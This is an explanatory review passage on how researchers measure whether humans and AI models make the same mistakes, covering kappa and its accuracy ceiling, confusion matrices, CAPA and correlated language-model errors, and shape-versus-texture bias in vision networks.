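On the cue-conflict pictures, kappa averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. It was slightly higher, at 0.080, between a person and AlexNet, a network from 2012. Pairs of networks agreed more closely than pairs of people did. The highest value, 0.793, was on the line drawings, between a network with 121 layers and one with 18 from a different family. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely used different strategies, while the networks' strategies were fairly similar to one another.

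The low values for people and networks are weaker evidence than they look, because the networks were much less accurate than the people. The table gives the average accuracy of the ten people and of ResNet-50, and the highest kappa those accuracies allow under the formula above.

| Pictures | People | ResNet-50 | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Line drawings | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
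| Silhouettes | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

On the line drawings, ResNet-50's error consistency with people could not have exceeded about 0.05, no matter which pictures it failed on. On the cue-conflict pictures, it reached 0.068, more than half of the highest value possible. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) likewise attributes the low values reported in 2020 at least partly to the large differences in accuracy.

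On silhouettes, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made errors more like people's. But these networks also tended to classify silhouettes more accurately, which raised the maximum kappa they could reach from about 0.40 for AlexNet to 0.59 for ResNet-152. Some of the trend may therefore reflect accuracy rather than a more humanlike strategy.

Comparing networks with each other avoids this problem. CORnet-S is a network modelled on the primate visual system, with connections that feed activity back for further processing. At the time it led Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well their activations predict the firing of neurons in a monkey's brain. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 were each right on 18% of the cue-conflict pictures, so their kappa could have been as high as 1. It was 0.711. They were both right or both wrong on about 91% of the pictures, compared with 70% expected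 by chance. With people, CORnet-S scored 0.066, no better than ResNet-50, despite its success at predicting activity inside the brain.

### Why agreement is necessary but not sufficient

Geirhos and colleagues call consistent errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shared strategy. If two systems process pictures in the same way, the same pictures should be hard for both. To show why the condition isn't sufficient, they give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different steps but always return the same result, so it's impossible to tell from the output which algorithm was used.

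Two systems with little in common can have a kappa well above zero because some pictures are harder than others. A photograph in which the dog is tiny and half hidden, for example, will be difficult for almost any system. Systems that make similar errors can also work differently inside. Geirhos and colleagues note that copies of a single network, trained from different random starting points, often differ substantially in their internal workings, and they leave open why networks still fail on such similar pictures.

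The claim that consistency is necessary also needs qualifying, because it applies only to errors that come from the strategy, and some errors are slips. Two pupils who both multiply by repeated addition, and who each lose count at random on a fifth of their sums, would have a kappa of about 0 despite using the same method. People looking at pictures also blink, lose concentration or press the wrong key. Such slips are presumably one reason why two people reached a kappa of only 0.331, and why a network's kappa with people should be compared with the value for pairs of people rather than with 1.

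### Kappa as a share of copied answers

A kappa of 0.331 is hard to interpret by itself. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give it a more concrete meaning. Imagine that the second observer copies the first observer's result, right or wrong, on a random share c of the pictures. On the rest it answers independently, with the same accuracy as the first. The two always agree on the copied pictures and agree at the chance rate on the others:

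observed = c + (1 − c) × expected

Putting this into the formula for kappa gives κ = c, where c is the fraction of results that one observer copies from the other. The two observers with 80% accuracy and a kappa of 0.5 therefore agree as often as they would if one had copied half of its results from the other. This interpretation of kappa is useful even if neither observer copied anything.

If the accuracies differ, kappa is the copied share multiplied by a correction factor. For a reference observer with accuracy a and a second observer with accuracy b, the factor is

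f = 2a(1 − a) ÷ [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

Suppose a person is right on 95% of pictures and a model is right on 70%. Even if the person is right on every picture the model gets right, so that their results match on 75% of pictures, kappa is only 0.22. Reading that value as "22% alike" would be badly wrong.

The factor equals 1 for every model if the person is right exactly half the time, so Klein and colleagues recommend pictures difficult enough to bring human accuracy close to 50%. In practice, they advise a compromise, which is to aim for human accuracy of around 75% and not go above 90%. If the person is right 75% of the time, the factor is 0.75 for a model with 50% accuracy and 1.25 for a model with 90% accuracy, so kappa underestimates or overestimates the copied share by up to a quarter over that range.

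### How many pictures are enough

Kappa depends heavily on a small number of errors, so it varies a lot from one set of pictures to another. Much of the earlier work reported it without a margin of uncertainty. Klein and colleagues estimate one by bootstrapping. If there are 400 pictures, they draw 400 at random from that set, allowing repeats, and recalculate kappa. They repeat this many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

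Klein and colleagues also used the copying model to simulate experiments in advance. With a true kappa of 0.5 and 400 pictures, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference researchers had reported between people and machines. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pictures, so it would be about 0.3 with 160 pictures and 0.13 with 1,000. They recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer. Small samples also pull the estimate down when an observer is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because some of the random draws then contain no errors or only errors, which makes kappa 0.

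They applied the method to model-vs-human, a 2021 benchmark that compares 52 models with people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The difference between people and machines survived: pairs of people agreed more than any model agreed with people. But no model's interval was separate from those of its neighbours in the ranking. The broad order was more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones, which means that about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. On Brain-Score the leading model was clear, but any of the top ten could have been second. (Brain-Score doesn't keep the models' individual answers, so for this part Klein and colleagues had to simulate them.)

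An interval shows how far kappa might change with different pictures, but it doesn't correct for unequal accuracy. Klein and colleagues point out that two people usually differ less in accuracy than a person and a model do, which favours pairs of people. To find out whether this explains the whole gap in kappa, we need models about as accurate as people.

### Blurring the pictures

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, report results on the same benchmark for OpenCLIP, a model trained to match pictures from the web with their captions. OpenCLIP is right slightly more often than people are, but its kappa with people is 0.28, compared with 0.43 for pairs of people. The difference in average accuracy is too small to limit kappa to 0.28.

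The previous record of 0.31 belonged to Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted to classify pictures. Those researchers had suggested that learning to generate images might give a model more human-like vision. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. So they removed fine detail from the pictures they gave to OpenCLIP, without retraining it.

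| Observer | Kappa with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures blurred | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, filter optimised for kappa | 0.38 | 0.73 |

Blurring closed more than half of the gap. The optimised filter also mainly removed fine detail, and it did only slightly better than blurring, although Wolff and colleagues had fitted it to the same pictures they tested it on. Shrinking the pictures is therefore enough to make an ordinary classifier score higher than Imagen. Giving Imagen full-resolution pictures would test the explanation directly.

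Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because people also lose fine detail when they see a picture for only a fifth of a second. The optics of the eye blur the image, and early visual processing is less sensitive to fine detail in brief flashes. When they replaced the blur with a filter based on measurements of human sensitivity at that duration, kappa was 0.365. If they are right, much of what looked like a difference in strategy came from the test, which gave the models details that the people had no time to see. Letting people look for longer would be a way to check this, but Wolff and colleagues decided against it because people would then make fewer errors, and more of those errors would be random slips.

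### Matching the difficulty

Kappa can also be misleading when researchers combine easy and hard pictures. Suppose two observers each classify 95% of 100 clear pictures and 25% of 100 badly distorted ones correctly, and their errors are independent within each group. Kappa is 0 within each group but 0.51 for all 200 pictures together, just because both observers do better on the clear ones.

Researchers therefore need to separate levels of difficulty, but they can't directly compare the settings of different distortions, because nobody can say in advance how much blur is equivalent to a given amount of visual noise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, use human accuracy as the common scale. They measure how much each distortion, at each strength, lowers people's accuracy compared with undistorted pictures. They then sort the conditions into four groups called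 reference, near, far and extreme. In the extreme group, people are only guessing and pairs of people show little agreement, so there is no human pattern for a model to match. Xu and colleagues therefore leave these pictures out when they compare models with people.

Their 31 models were convolutional networks, vision transformers (which divide a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another) and vision-language models (which learn from pictures and text together). They ranked the models by a score that combined kappa with agreement on the particular wrong answer, expressed as a proportion of the agreement between people. Vision-language models did well on both the near and the far pictures. Convolutional networks scored higher than transformers on the near pictures but lower on the far ones, a difference that a single average over all the pictures would have hidden. None of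 the 31 models agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with one another.

However, matching how hard the pictures are for people doesn't match how hard they are for the models. On heavily blurred pictures, the convolutional networks were much less accurate than people, and their kappa fell almost to zero. As with the 2020 line drawings, kappa may not have been able to go much higher.

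### Models that see better than people

Newer models complicate the conclusion that no model comes close. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including commercial ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, on 80 of the silhouettes that ten people had classified in the earlier experiment. The average kappa between two people was 0.489. Four commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 0.54 and 0.59.

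These four models do not agree with people better than people agree with each other. Athreya and Malladi compared each model with the ten people as a group, and the most typical person scored 0.616 against the group. Agreement between individual people varied widely, with a kappa of 0.150 for one pair and 0.812 for another. The test used 80 pictures, far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human average. Silhouettes have no texture or interior detail, and in the 2020 study networks' errors already resembled people's more on silhouettes than on other altered pictures. The result shows that some current models can match the human pattern of errors on one kind of picture, which no network did in the 2020 study.

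Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, and 30 of those had a kappa below the human average. Athreya and Malladi take this as evidence that accuracy and human-likeness are separate properties. They argue that kappa can vary freely whatever a model's accuracy, but this is only partly true, because a gap in accuracy between a model and a person limits how high their kappa can be. People classified about 72% of these silhouettes correctly. A model that classified 90% correctly could not have a kappa above about 0.44 with a person of that accuracy, so it would fall below the human average even if the person also made every one of its errors.

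The problem gets worse as models improve. Wolff and colleagues calculated the best kappa that any set of answers could achieve on the model-vs-human benchmark. The maximum is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. It is below 1 because people disagree among themselves, so no one set of answers can match them all. As accuracy approaches 100%, the best possible kappa falls to 0. A nearly perfect classifier would therefore have a low kappa whatever its strategy.

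One remedy is to find pictures that are hard for the models as well. Blur and noise no longer work well, because models trained on pictures from the web have seen plenty of both. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six stranger distortions for *LAION-C*. One rebuilds a picture from small tiles that are themselves photographs, and another covers it with patches from other pictures. Nineteen people viewed the distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds each and gave 11,400 answers in total. The average person was right 47% of the time, the best person 55% and the best model 67.5%.

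Kappa between models and people stayed below about 0.45. Li and colleagues infer that the models matched or overtook people by using different strategies, and suggest that some of them used whatever background was still visible. This is plausible for the patches, which at the highest setting covered more than 90% of the object. With people's accuracy so close to 50%, kappa is also nearly equal to the copied share in Klein's model, so the accuracy gap barely distorts it. But Li and colleagues compared each model with the full list of human answers, which covered pictures from almost clear to almost unrecognisable. As in the example with 200 pictures, some of the agreement may come only from that range of difficulty, in which case kappa overestimates how closely the models resemble people.

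The experiment has no value for pairs of people, because each participant saw different pictures. On the older benchmark, pairs of people averaged 0.43. If the figure were similar here, the models at the top of the range would already agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Showing each picture to a second person would provide the missing value.

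## Confusion structure: which wrong answer is given

Kappa measures whether two systems fail on the same items, regardless of which wrong answers they give. A *confusion matrix* is a table showing how often a system gave each wrong answer in place of each correct one.

In an invented example, two classifiers label 40 pictures, ten each of tomatoes, red chillies, limes and cucumbers. Both label the same 32 correctly and get the other 8 wrong, so their kappa is 1. In each cell below, the first number is the count of classifier A's answers and the second is the count of classifier B's.

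| Picture shows | "Tomato" | "Chilli" | "Lime" | "Cucumber" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 7 / 7 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| Chilli | 2 / 0 | 8 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| Lime | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 9 | 1 / 0 |
| Cucumber | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 8 / 8 |

A's wrong answers have the right colour but the wrong shape, while B's have the right shape but the wrong colour. This suggests that A relies more on colour and B more on shape, although their records of right and wrong answers are identical.

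A confusion matrix loses information too, because it adds together all the pictures of one kind. A third classifier that also mistook three tomatoes for chillies would have the same entry as A, even if it got three different tomatoes wrong.

### People, monkeys and networks in 2018

That loss affected what Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) found in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*. They rendered 24 objects, such as a camel, a dog and a zebra, from 3D models. Each object appeared in 100 pictures at a random position, size and angle, against an unrelated photographic background. A picture flashed for a tenth of a second, followed by clear views of two objects, and the participant chose the one that had been in the picture. The 24 objects make 276 pairs, which came up in random order.

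The human data came from 1,472 people, who completed about 927,000 trials online. Five rhesus macaques completed about 836,000, tapping a tablet in their home cages for juice. The convolutional networks, including AlexNet, ResNet and Inception-v3, had been trained on ImageNet, and the researchers retrained only the last layer to choose among the 24 objects. Each trial offered only two answers, so the confusion matrix is built from pairs of objects, and each cell shows how well a system tells one object from another, such as a camel from a dog.

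To compare a system with people, Rajalingham and colleagues correlated the two patterns and corrected for noise:

consistency = r(system, people) ÷ √(r(system, system) × r(people, people))

The two terms under the root are correlations between random halves of the same data. A perfect copy of the pooled human participants should score 1, no matter how noisy the measurements are.

| Compared with the pooled people | Pairs of objects | Single pictures | Single pictures, by wrong option |
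|---|---|---|---|
| Five other people | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Five monkeys | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Inception-v3, the most humanlike network | above 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

On pairs of objects, all the networks were at least as close to people as the monkeys were. A simple comparison of pixels scored only 0.41, so the result wasn't trivial. On single pictures, every network fell clearly below the monkeys.

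The conclusions differ because the first comparison averages over a hundred pictures of each object. Two systems might both confuse camels with dogs on 30% of trials, one when the camel faces away and the other when the background is cluttered, and their averages would match. For the picture-level scores, the researchers subtracted each object's average, so matching humans on how hard camels are in general did not raise a network's score. In the human data, 52% of the variation between pictures remained after this subtraction, and the comparison of object pairs could not detect any of it.

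Rajalingham and colleagues found little that explained why particular pictures were hard for the networks. People, monkeys and Inception-v3 all did better when the object was large, central and seen from a familiar angle. Together with contrast, these properties explained only about 10% of the networks' departures from the human pattern. Giving the network retina-like input, changing its final classifier or training it on similar synthetic pictures did not significantly improve the match.

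The departures were systematic, though. Copies of Inception-v3 trained from different starting points shared 79% of the reliable variation in them, and networks with very different architectures still shared 70%. When the researchers trained the same architecture further on synthetic images, the shared portion fell to 57%. The networks' mistakes therefore seem to have depended at least as much on their training images as on their architecture.

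These results are for networks from 2018 or earlier. Among the ImageNet-trained networks, the more accurate ones also matched people better on single pictures (r = 0.97). Rajalingham and colleagues thought it possible but unlikely that larger successors would close the gap. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) included behavioural tests like this one in their benchmark, *Brain-Score*, to track progress.

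Monkeys have remained close to people on this kind of task. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* reports picture-by-picture correlations with people of 0.77 for macaques and 0.73 for marmosets, which are much smaller monkeys, on the same images. How networks compare with primates now depends on how the networks were trained. *How monkeys carve up the visual world* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment by Han Zhang and colleagues in which three monkeys learned more than ten ways of sorting pictures, such as animate versus inanimate, and then sorted new ones. The monkeys' behaviour was most like that of networks trained on images alone, while people's was closer to that of networks trained to match images with language. The monkeys also failed to extend a rule separating Eastern from Western objects, which people applied well. Learning a rule is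 a different task from recognising a camel at a glance, so this does not overturn the 2018 result, but networks can no longer be treated as one kind of system when they are compared with primates.

### Measuring shared mistakes in language models

Language models often take multiple-choice tests, which record each wrong answer a model chooses. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extends kappa to use this information. Its measure, CAPA, keeps kappa's formula but defines agreement differently.

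A language model assigns a probability to each option. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. On a single question this is the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over the options o, and CAPA averages it over all the questions. Expected agreement assumes that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly. If p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and each question has n options, then

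expected = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) ÷ (n − 1)

For the two vegetable classifiers, which give one answer each with no probabilities, the observed agreement is 0.80. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.653, so CAPA is 0.147 ÷ 0.347, or about 0.42, whereas kappa was 1. CAPA is well above 0 because A and B are right on the same pictures, even though they never give the same wrong answer.

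Using probabilities prevents a tiny difference from counting as a complete disagreement, such as when one model gives an option a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.49. However, a model that assigned 0.5 to each option on every two-option question would have a CAPA of 0 with an exact copy of itself. A low CAPA can therefore reflect low confidence instead of a different strategy.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The trend also appeared when they ignored the probabilities, so rising confidence cannot fully explain it.

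*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer on the questions they both get wrong. The vegetable classifiers would score 0. The paper's data came from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
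| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The agreement expected by chance is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models there agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. In a third experiment, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

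Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models agreed most. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. Agreement also rose with accuracy. According to their HELM regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on about 60% of their joint errors, and two models one standard deviation more accurate would agree on about 74%.

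Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which were about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Other models agreed far less on the same questions, so the questions alone are unlikely to explain this. The two models are probably related in some way, but their errors don't show how.

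### Predicting which models will fail together

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether ordinary writing could predict shared failures. They collected about 50 replies from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how different two models' replies were with a file-compression program. If C(x) is the compressed length of a reply x, and xy is two replies joined together, the distance is

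(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) ÷ max(C(x), C(y))

Replies with many patterns in common compress well together, so the distance between them is small. Tieman and Markou also scrambled the order of each reply's bytes and measured the distances again. They then removed the part of the original distance that could be predicted from the scrambled one, leaving differences in how the models arrange their text.

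The same models answered each question in ten benchmarks five times. For each pair of models, the researchers took the cases in which at least one was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. Some wrong options are chosen by almost every model, so the researchers used the other 36 models to estimate the agreement expected on each question and corrected for it.

Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer failures. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the individual interval excluded zero on only four. The relationship is weak, but the writing being compared was unrelated to the test questions. Similarity of meaning by itself barely predicted shared failures.

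Tieman and Markou point out that their outcome combines failing on the same question with choosing the same wrong answer. The compression measure might therefore pick up shared blind spots, a shared attraction to particular options, or both. The method can detect which models are unusually alike, but it could miss a faulty strategy that all 38 models use. The other 36 models would raise the expected agreement for each pair, and the correction would remove the evidence of that strategy along with the effect of tempting options.

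### Other reasons for giving the same wrong answer

Shared wrong answers suggest a shared strategy only if nothing else explains them. Several other causes can produce the same overlap, and each needs its own control.

| Cause | Control |
|---|---|
| A tempting wrong option | Rewrite the options, ask for an open answer, or compare with people's wrong answers |
| A difficult question | Compare questions of equal difficulty, or simulate models that differ only in skill |
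| A preference for one answer letter | Rotate the options |
| A mistake in the answer key | Check the key and drop doubtful questions |
| Common training data | Train one architecture on different data, or write new questions |

The 33% chance rate for HELM assumes that all three wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Suppose instead that every model chooses one of them in 76% of its errors and each of the other two in 12%. Two models whose errors were otherwise independent would then give the same wrong answer on 0.76² + 0.12² + 0.12², or about 61%, of the questions they both got wrong, which is as high as the average Kim and colleagues found.

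In *FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark based on professional finance exams, 92% of the models' wrong answers to the median hard question fell on a single option. If the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options, the figure would have been 61%. The paper cautions that this does not establish a common internal mechanism, because examiners deliberately write wrong options that imitate plausible mistakes.

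A figure of 61% can arise by chance when only a few answers are compared. If three models chose at random among three wrong options, the most popular option would receive 63% of their answers on average. *ADAGE* (2026), which tests analogies between proverbs, uses 33% as its baseline for a similar statistic and treats a value above 50% in Amharic as a sign of shared weaknesses. The models were close to chance in Amharic, so some or all of that overlap could be coincidence.

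A wrong option that is tempting in itself should attract people as well as models. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared models' answers with those of human test-takers on 502 reading questions. The models' answers identified the wrong option most popular with people on 53.9% of the questions, compared with 34.9% by chance. Tempting options therefore explain some of the models' choices, but the match with people is far from complete.

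Models can evidently share errors even on open questions, which offer no wrong options to choose from. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models for rough estimates of 529 quantities. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, as if pulled towards a number around a million. Even after this trend was removed, the errors of different models on the same questions correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Fortuna and Bertalanič don't claim to know why, but list similar training text, properties of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes. They flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

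Wrong answer keys are a bigger problem for accurate models. If the key is wrong on 3 questions in 100, two excellent models will both give the true answer to those three and be marked wrong. Those three make up 3 of the 10 errors of a model that scores 90%, but at most 3 of the 60 errors of a model that scores 40%. The remaining errors of accurate models are also less likely to be random guesses. Both effects would make mistakes more similar as accuracy rises, even if the models' strategies did not converge. Kim and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their measure ignores differences in difficulty and treats all wrong answers alike, although some may be closer to correct and chosen more often by better models.

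As with pictures, differences in difficulty alone can make wrong answers overlap. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares models' reasoning across languages, found that shared wrong answers were concentrated on hard items and adjusted its comparisons for this. Goel and colleagues sorted questions by how many models answered them correctly. Similarity was roughly the same at each level, rising slightly for the hardest questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain much of their trend.

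Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, controlled for difficulty and then found a less obvious cause. Ali gave 24 models 500 multiple-choice questions and looked for groups of questions that the models tended to get right or wrong together. Differences in skill alone produce some grouping, so Ali simulated models that differ in nothing else. In a standard version of such a simulation,

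probability of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's skill, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The real answers showed more grouping than the simulated ones, as they would if several models lacked the same piece of knowledge.

Ali then rotated the options without changing the question, so that the correct answer moved from B to C, for example. The grouping followed the letter of the correct answer. Much of it came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A in 81% of its replies and so did well whenever A was correct. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four rotations, a marginal excess remained, but it disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each set of closely related models.

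Common training data is the hardest cause to separate from strategy, because training can give two models the same strategy or just the same false fact. Two models trained on the false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia will make the same mistake even if they retrieve it differently. Goel and colleagues offer some evidence that training affects how similar models' mistakes are. A Falcon model and a Llama model had a CAPA of 0.04 before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and 0.17 afterward. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers use similar data for this stage, though tuning might also have raised CAPA by making the models more confident.

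They also compared a Falcon model built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models differ. It does seem to help, though, since the tuned Mamba model had a CAPA of only 0.07 with the same Llama model. With so few models, however, neither comparison isolates the cause of its result. Training one architecture on several datasets, and several architectures on one dataset, would do so. Questions about invented facts supplied in the prompt would also help, since no model could have memorised the wrong answers.

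### Confusion inside the network

If two networks still make the same confusions after these controls, researchers can look at how the confusions develop inside each one. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) build confusion matrices for a network's intermediate layers with a method called GRAPHIC. They train a linear classifier, or probe, to predict a picture's category from one layer's activations. The probe labels new pictures, and its mistakes fill the matrix for that layer. Training the probe on the true labels shows how separable the categories are there, and training it on the network's own answers shows what the network has learned.

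GRAPHIC treats each confusion matrix as a graph. Each category is a node, and an arrow from one category to another is weighted by the fraction of pictures that the classifier confuses in that direction. An algorithm then finds groups of categories that are often confused with one another. Fröhlich and colleagues applied this to a convolutional network and a vision transformer trained on pictures from 100 categories. Early in training, many of the wrong answers fell in a few categories. Later, the confusions formed meaningful groups such as animals and trees.

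Some confusions suggested which cues the network was using. It seemed to tell tree species apart partly by seasonal colour, which would fail on a maple photographed in the wrong season. It also confused flatfish with men, possibly because anglers pose for photos with their catch.

Two networks with the same final confusion matrix might separate maples from oaks at different layers, which would be evidence that they process the pictures differently. But a probe can find information that a network doesn't use. To test the colour explanation, an experimenter could recolour the leaves, or remove the colour information from the layer, and see whether the network starts to confuse maples with oaks.

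## Shape or texture: pictures that set two cues against each other

A confusion matrix reveals a preference for colour or shape only if a system makes enough mistakes. A cue conflict, which sets two cues against each other, tests for such a preference more directly. The best-known example in computer vision is a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People call it a cat, but a standard network trained on ImageNet called it an Indian elephant. Researchers concluded from pictures like this one that such networks recognise objects by texture and people recognise them by shape. Others now dispute what the pictures show about the networks.

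### How to make a cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) asked whether convolutional networks (CNNs) rely on an object's overall shape or on surface patterns such as fur. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which remove the texture. But these pictures look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, so the unfamiliar style might have caused the failures. The researchers needed more natural-looking pictures that contained both shape and texture.

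The researchers made these pictures by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. For example, the algorithm takes a photograph of a cat and one of elephant skin, and uses a trained network's activations to describe each. It then adjusts a new image until its layout matches the cat photograph's and the statistics of its local patterns match those of the skin. A bottle has no obvious texture, so the researchers used a photograph of many bottles side by side as the texture.

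The four networks in the study recognised all the source pictures, which showed 160 objects and 48 textures from 16 categories. From these the researchers made 1,280 pictures, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. They left out of the analysis the 80 pictures in which the two categories were the same, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture.

*Shape bias* is the share of shape choices among all choices that match either cue:

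shape bias = shape choices ÷ (shape choices + texture choices)

Suppose a network's answer matches the shape on 180 of the other 1,200 pictures, the texture on 620 and neither on 400. Its shape bias is 180 ÷ 800, or 22.5%, because the calculation leaves out the 400 answers that match neither.

### The original results

Ten people answered by clicking on icons of the 16 categories. The instructions asked which object they saw and did not mention shape or texture. The 2020 study of error consistency later reused their answers.

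| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylized pictures | 81% |

For the last row, the researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped predict the category. The same architecture, trained on these pictures, mostly chose shape. The training and test pictures were made with different style-transfer methods, so familiarity with one method's quirks does not explain the change.

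Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the preference for texture came from the training data. Training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn about whole objects. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When they trained and tested it on the stylized pictures, the figure was only 10%.

### Shape bias and agreement with people

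If networks differ from people partly because they use different cues, a network that chooses shape more often should also make more human-like errors. In their 2020 study of error consistency, Geirhos and colleagues compared networks with different amounts of stylized training. The kappa values are for cue-conflict pictures.

| Shape bias | Kappa with people |
|---|---|
| 20.5% | 0.066 |
| 21.4% | 0.068 |
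| 34.7% | 0.098 |
| 81.4% | 0.195 |

Kappa nearly tripled but stayed well below the 0.331 for pairs of people. This supports the idea that the choice of cue accounts for some of the disagreement between people and networks.

The support is limited because naming the shape counts as correct on these pictures. A network that switches from texture to shape becomes more accurate, and this raises its maximum possible kappa. For example, if the network with 81.4% shape bias named the shape on 60% of the pictures, its maximum would be 0.59, compared with about 0.12 for ResNet-50. Its actual kappa of 0.195 would then be a smaller share of its maximum than ResNet-50's was. The rise in kappa might therefore come largely from the scoring. The first two rows are also almost identical, so the trend rests on about three points, and none of them concerns ordinary photographs.

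### Preference under conflict and reliance in ordinary pictures

The more basic objection is that a forced choice between two cues measures which one a network follows when they conflict, and the network may not need that cue. The rats in the cross-shaped maze turned left on day 16 even though they still remembered the place. Similarly, a network might follow texture whenever the cues disagree and still recognise nearly every photograph without texture.

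Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make this argument and add three objections to the pictures and the procedure. The "texture" also includes colour and pieces of outline. It fills the background as well as the object, so it covers more of the picture than the shape does. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

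Their alternative is *feature suppression*, which weakens one feature of an ordinary picture and measures how much accuracy falls. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. They smoothed away texture with a filter that kept most edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people took part, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives the share of original accuracy that each observer kept.

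| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The claim about local shape needs care because the manipulations were not equally strong. By their own measures, a filter at nearly the same setting left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left only 18% of the shape. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from shuffling simply because shuffling removed more. Shuffling also creates new edges where the pieces meet, as they acknowledge.

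Comparisons within a column are safer, since every observer saw the same pictures. People lost 2% of their accuracy when the texture was smoothed, while the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. This older network therefore depended on texture much more than people did, though it could usually classify the pictures without it.

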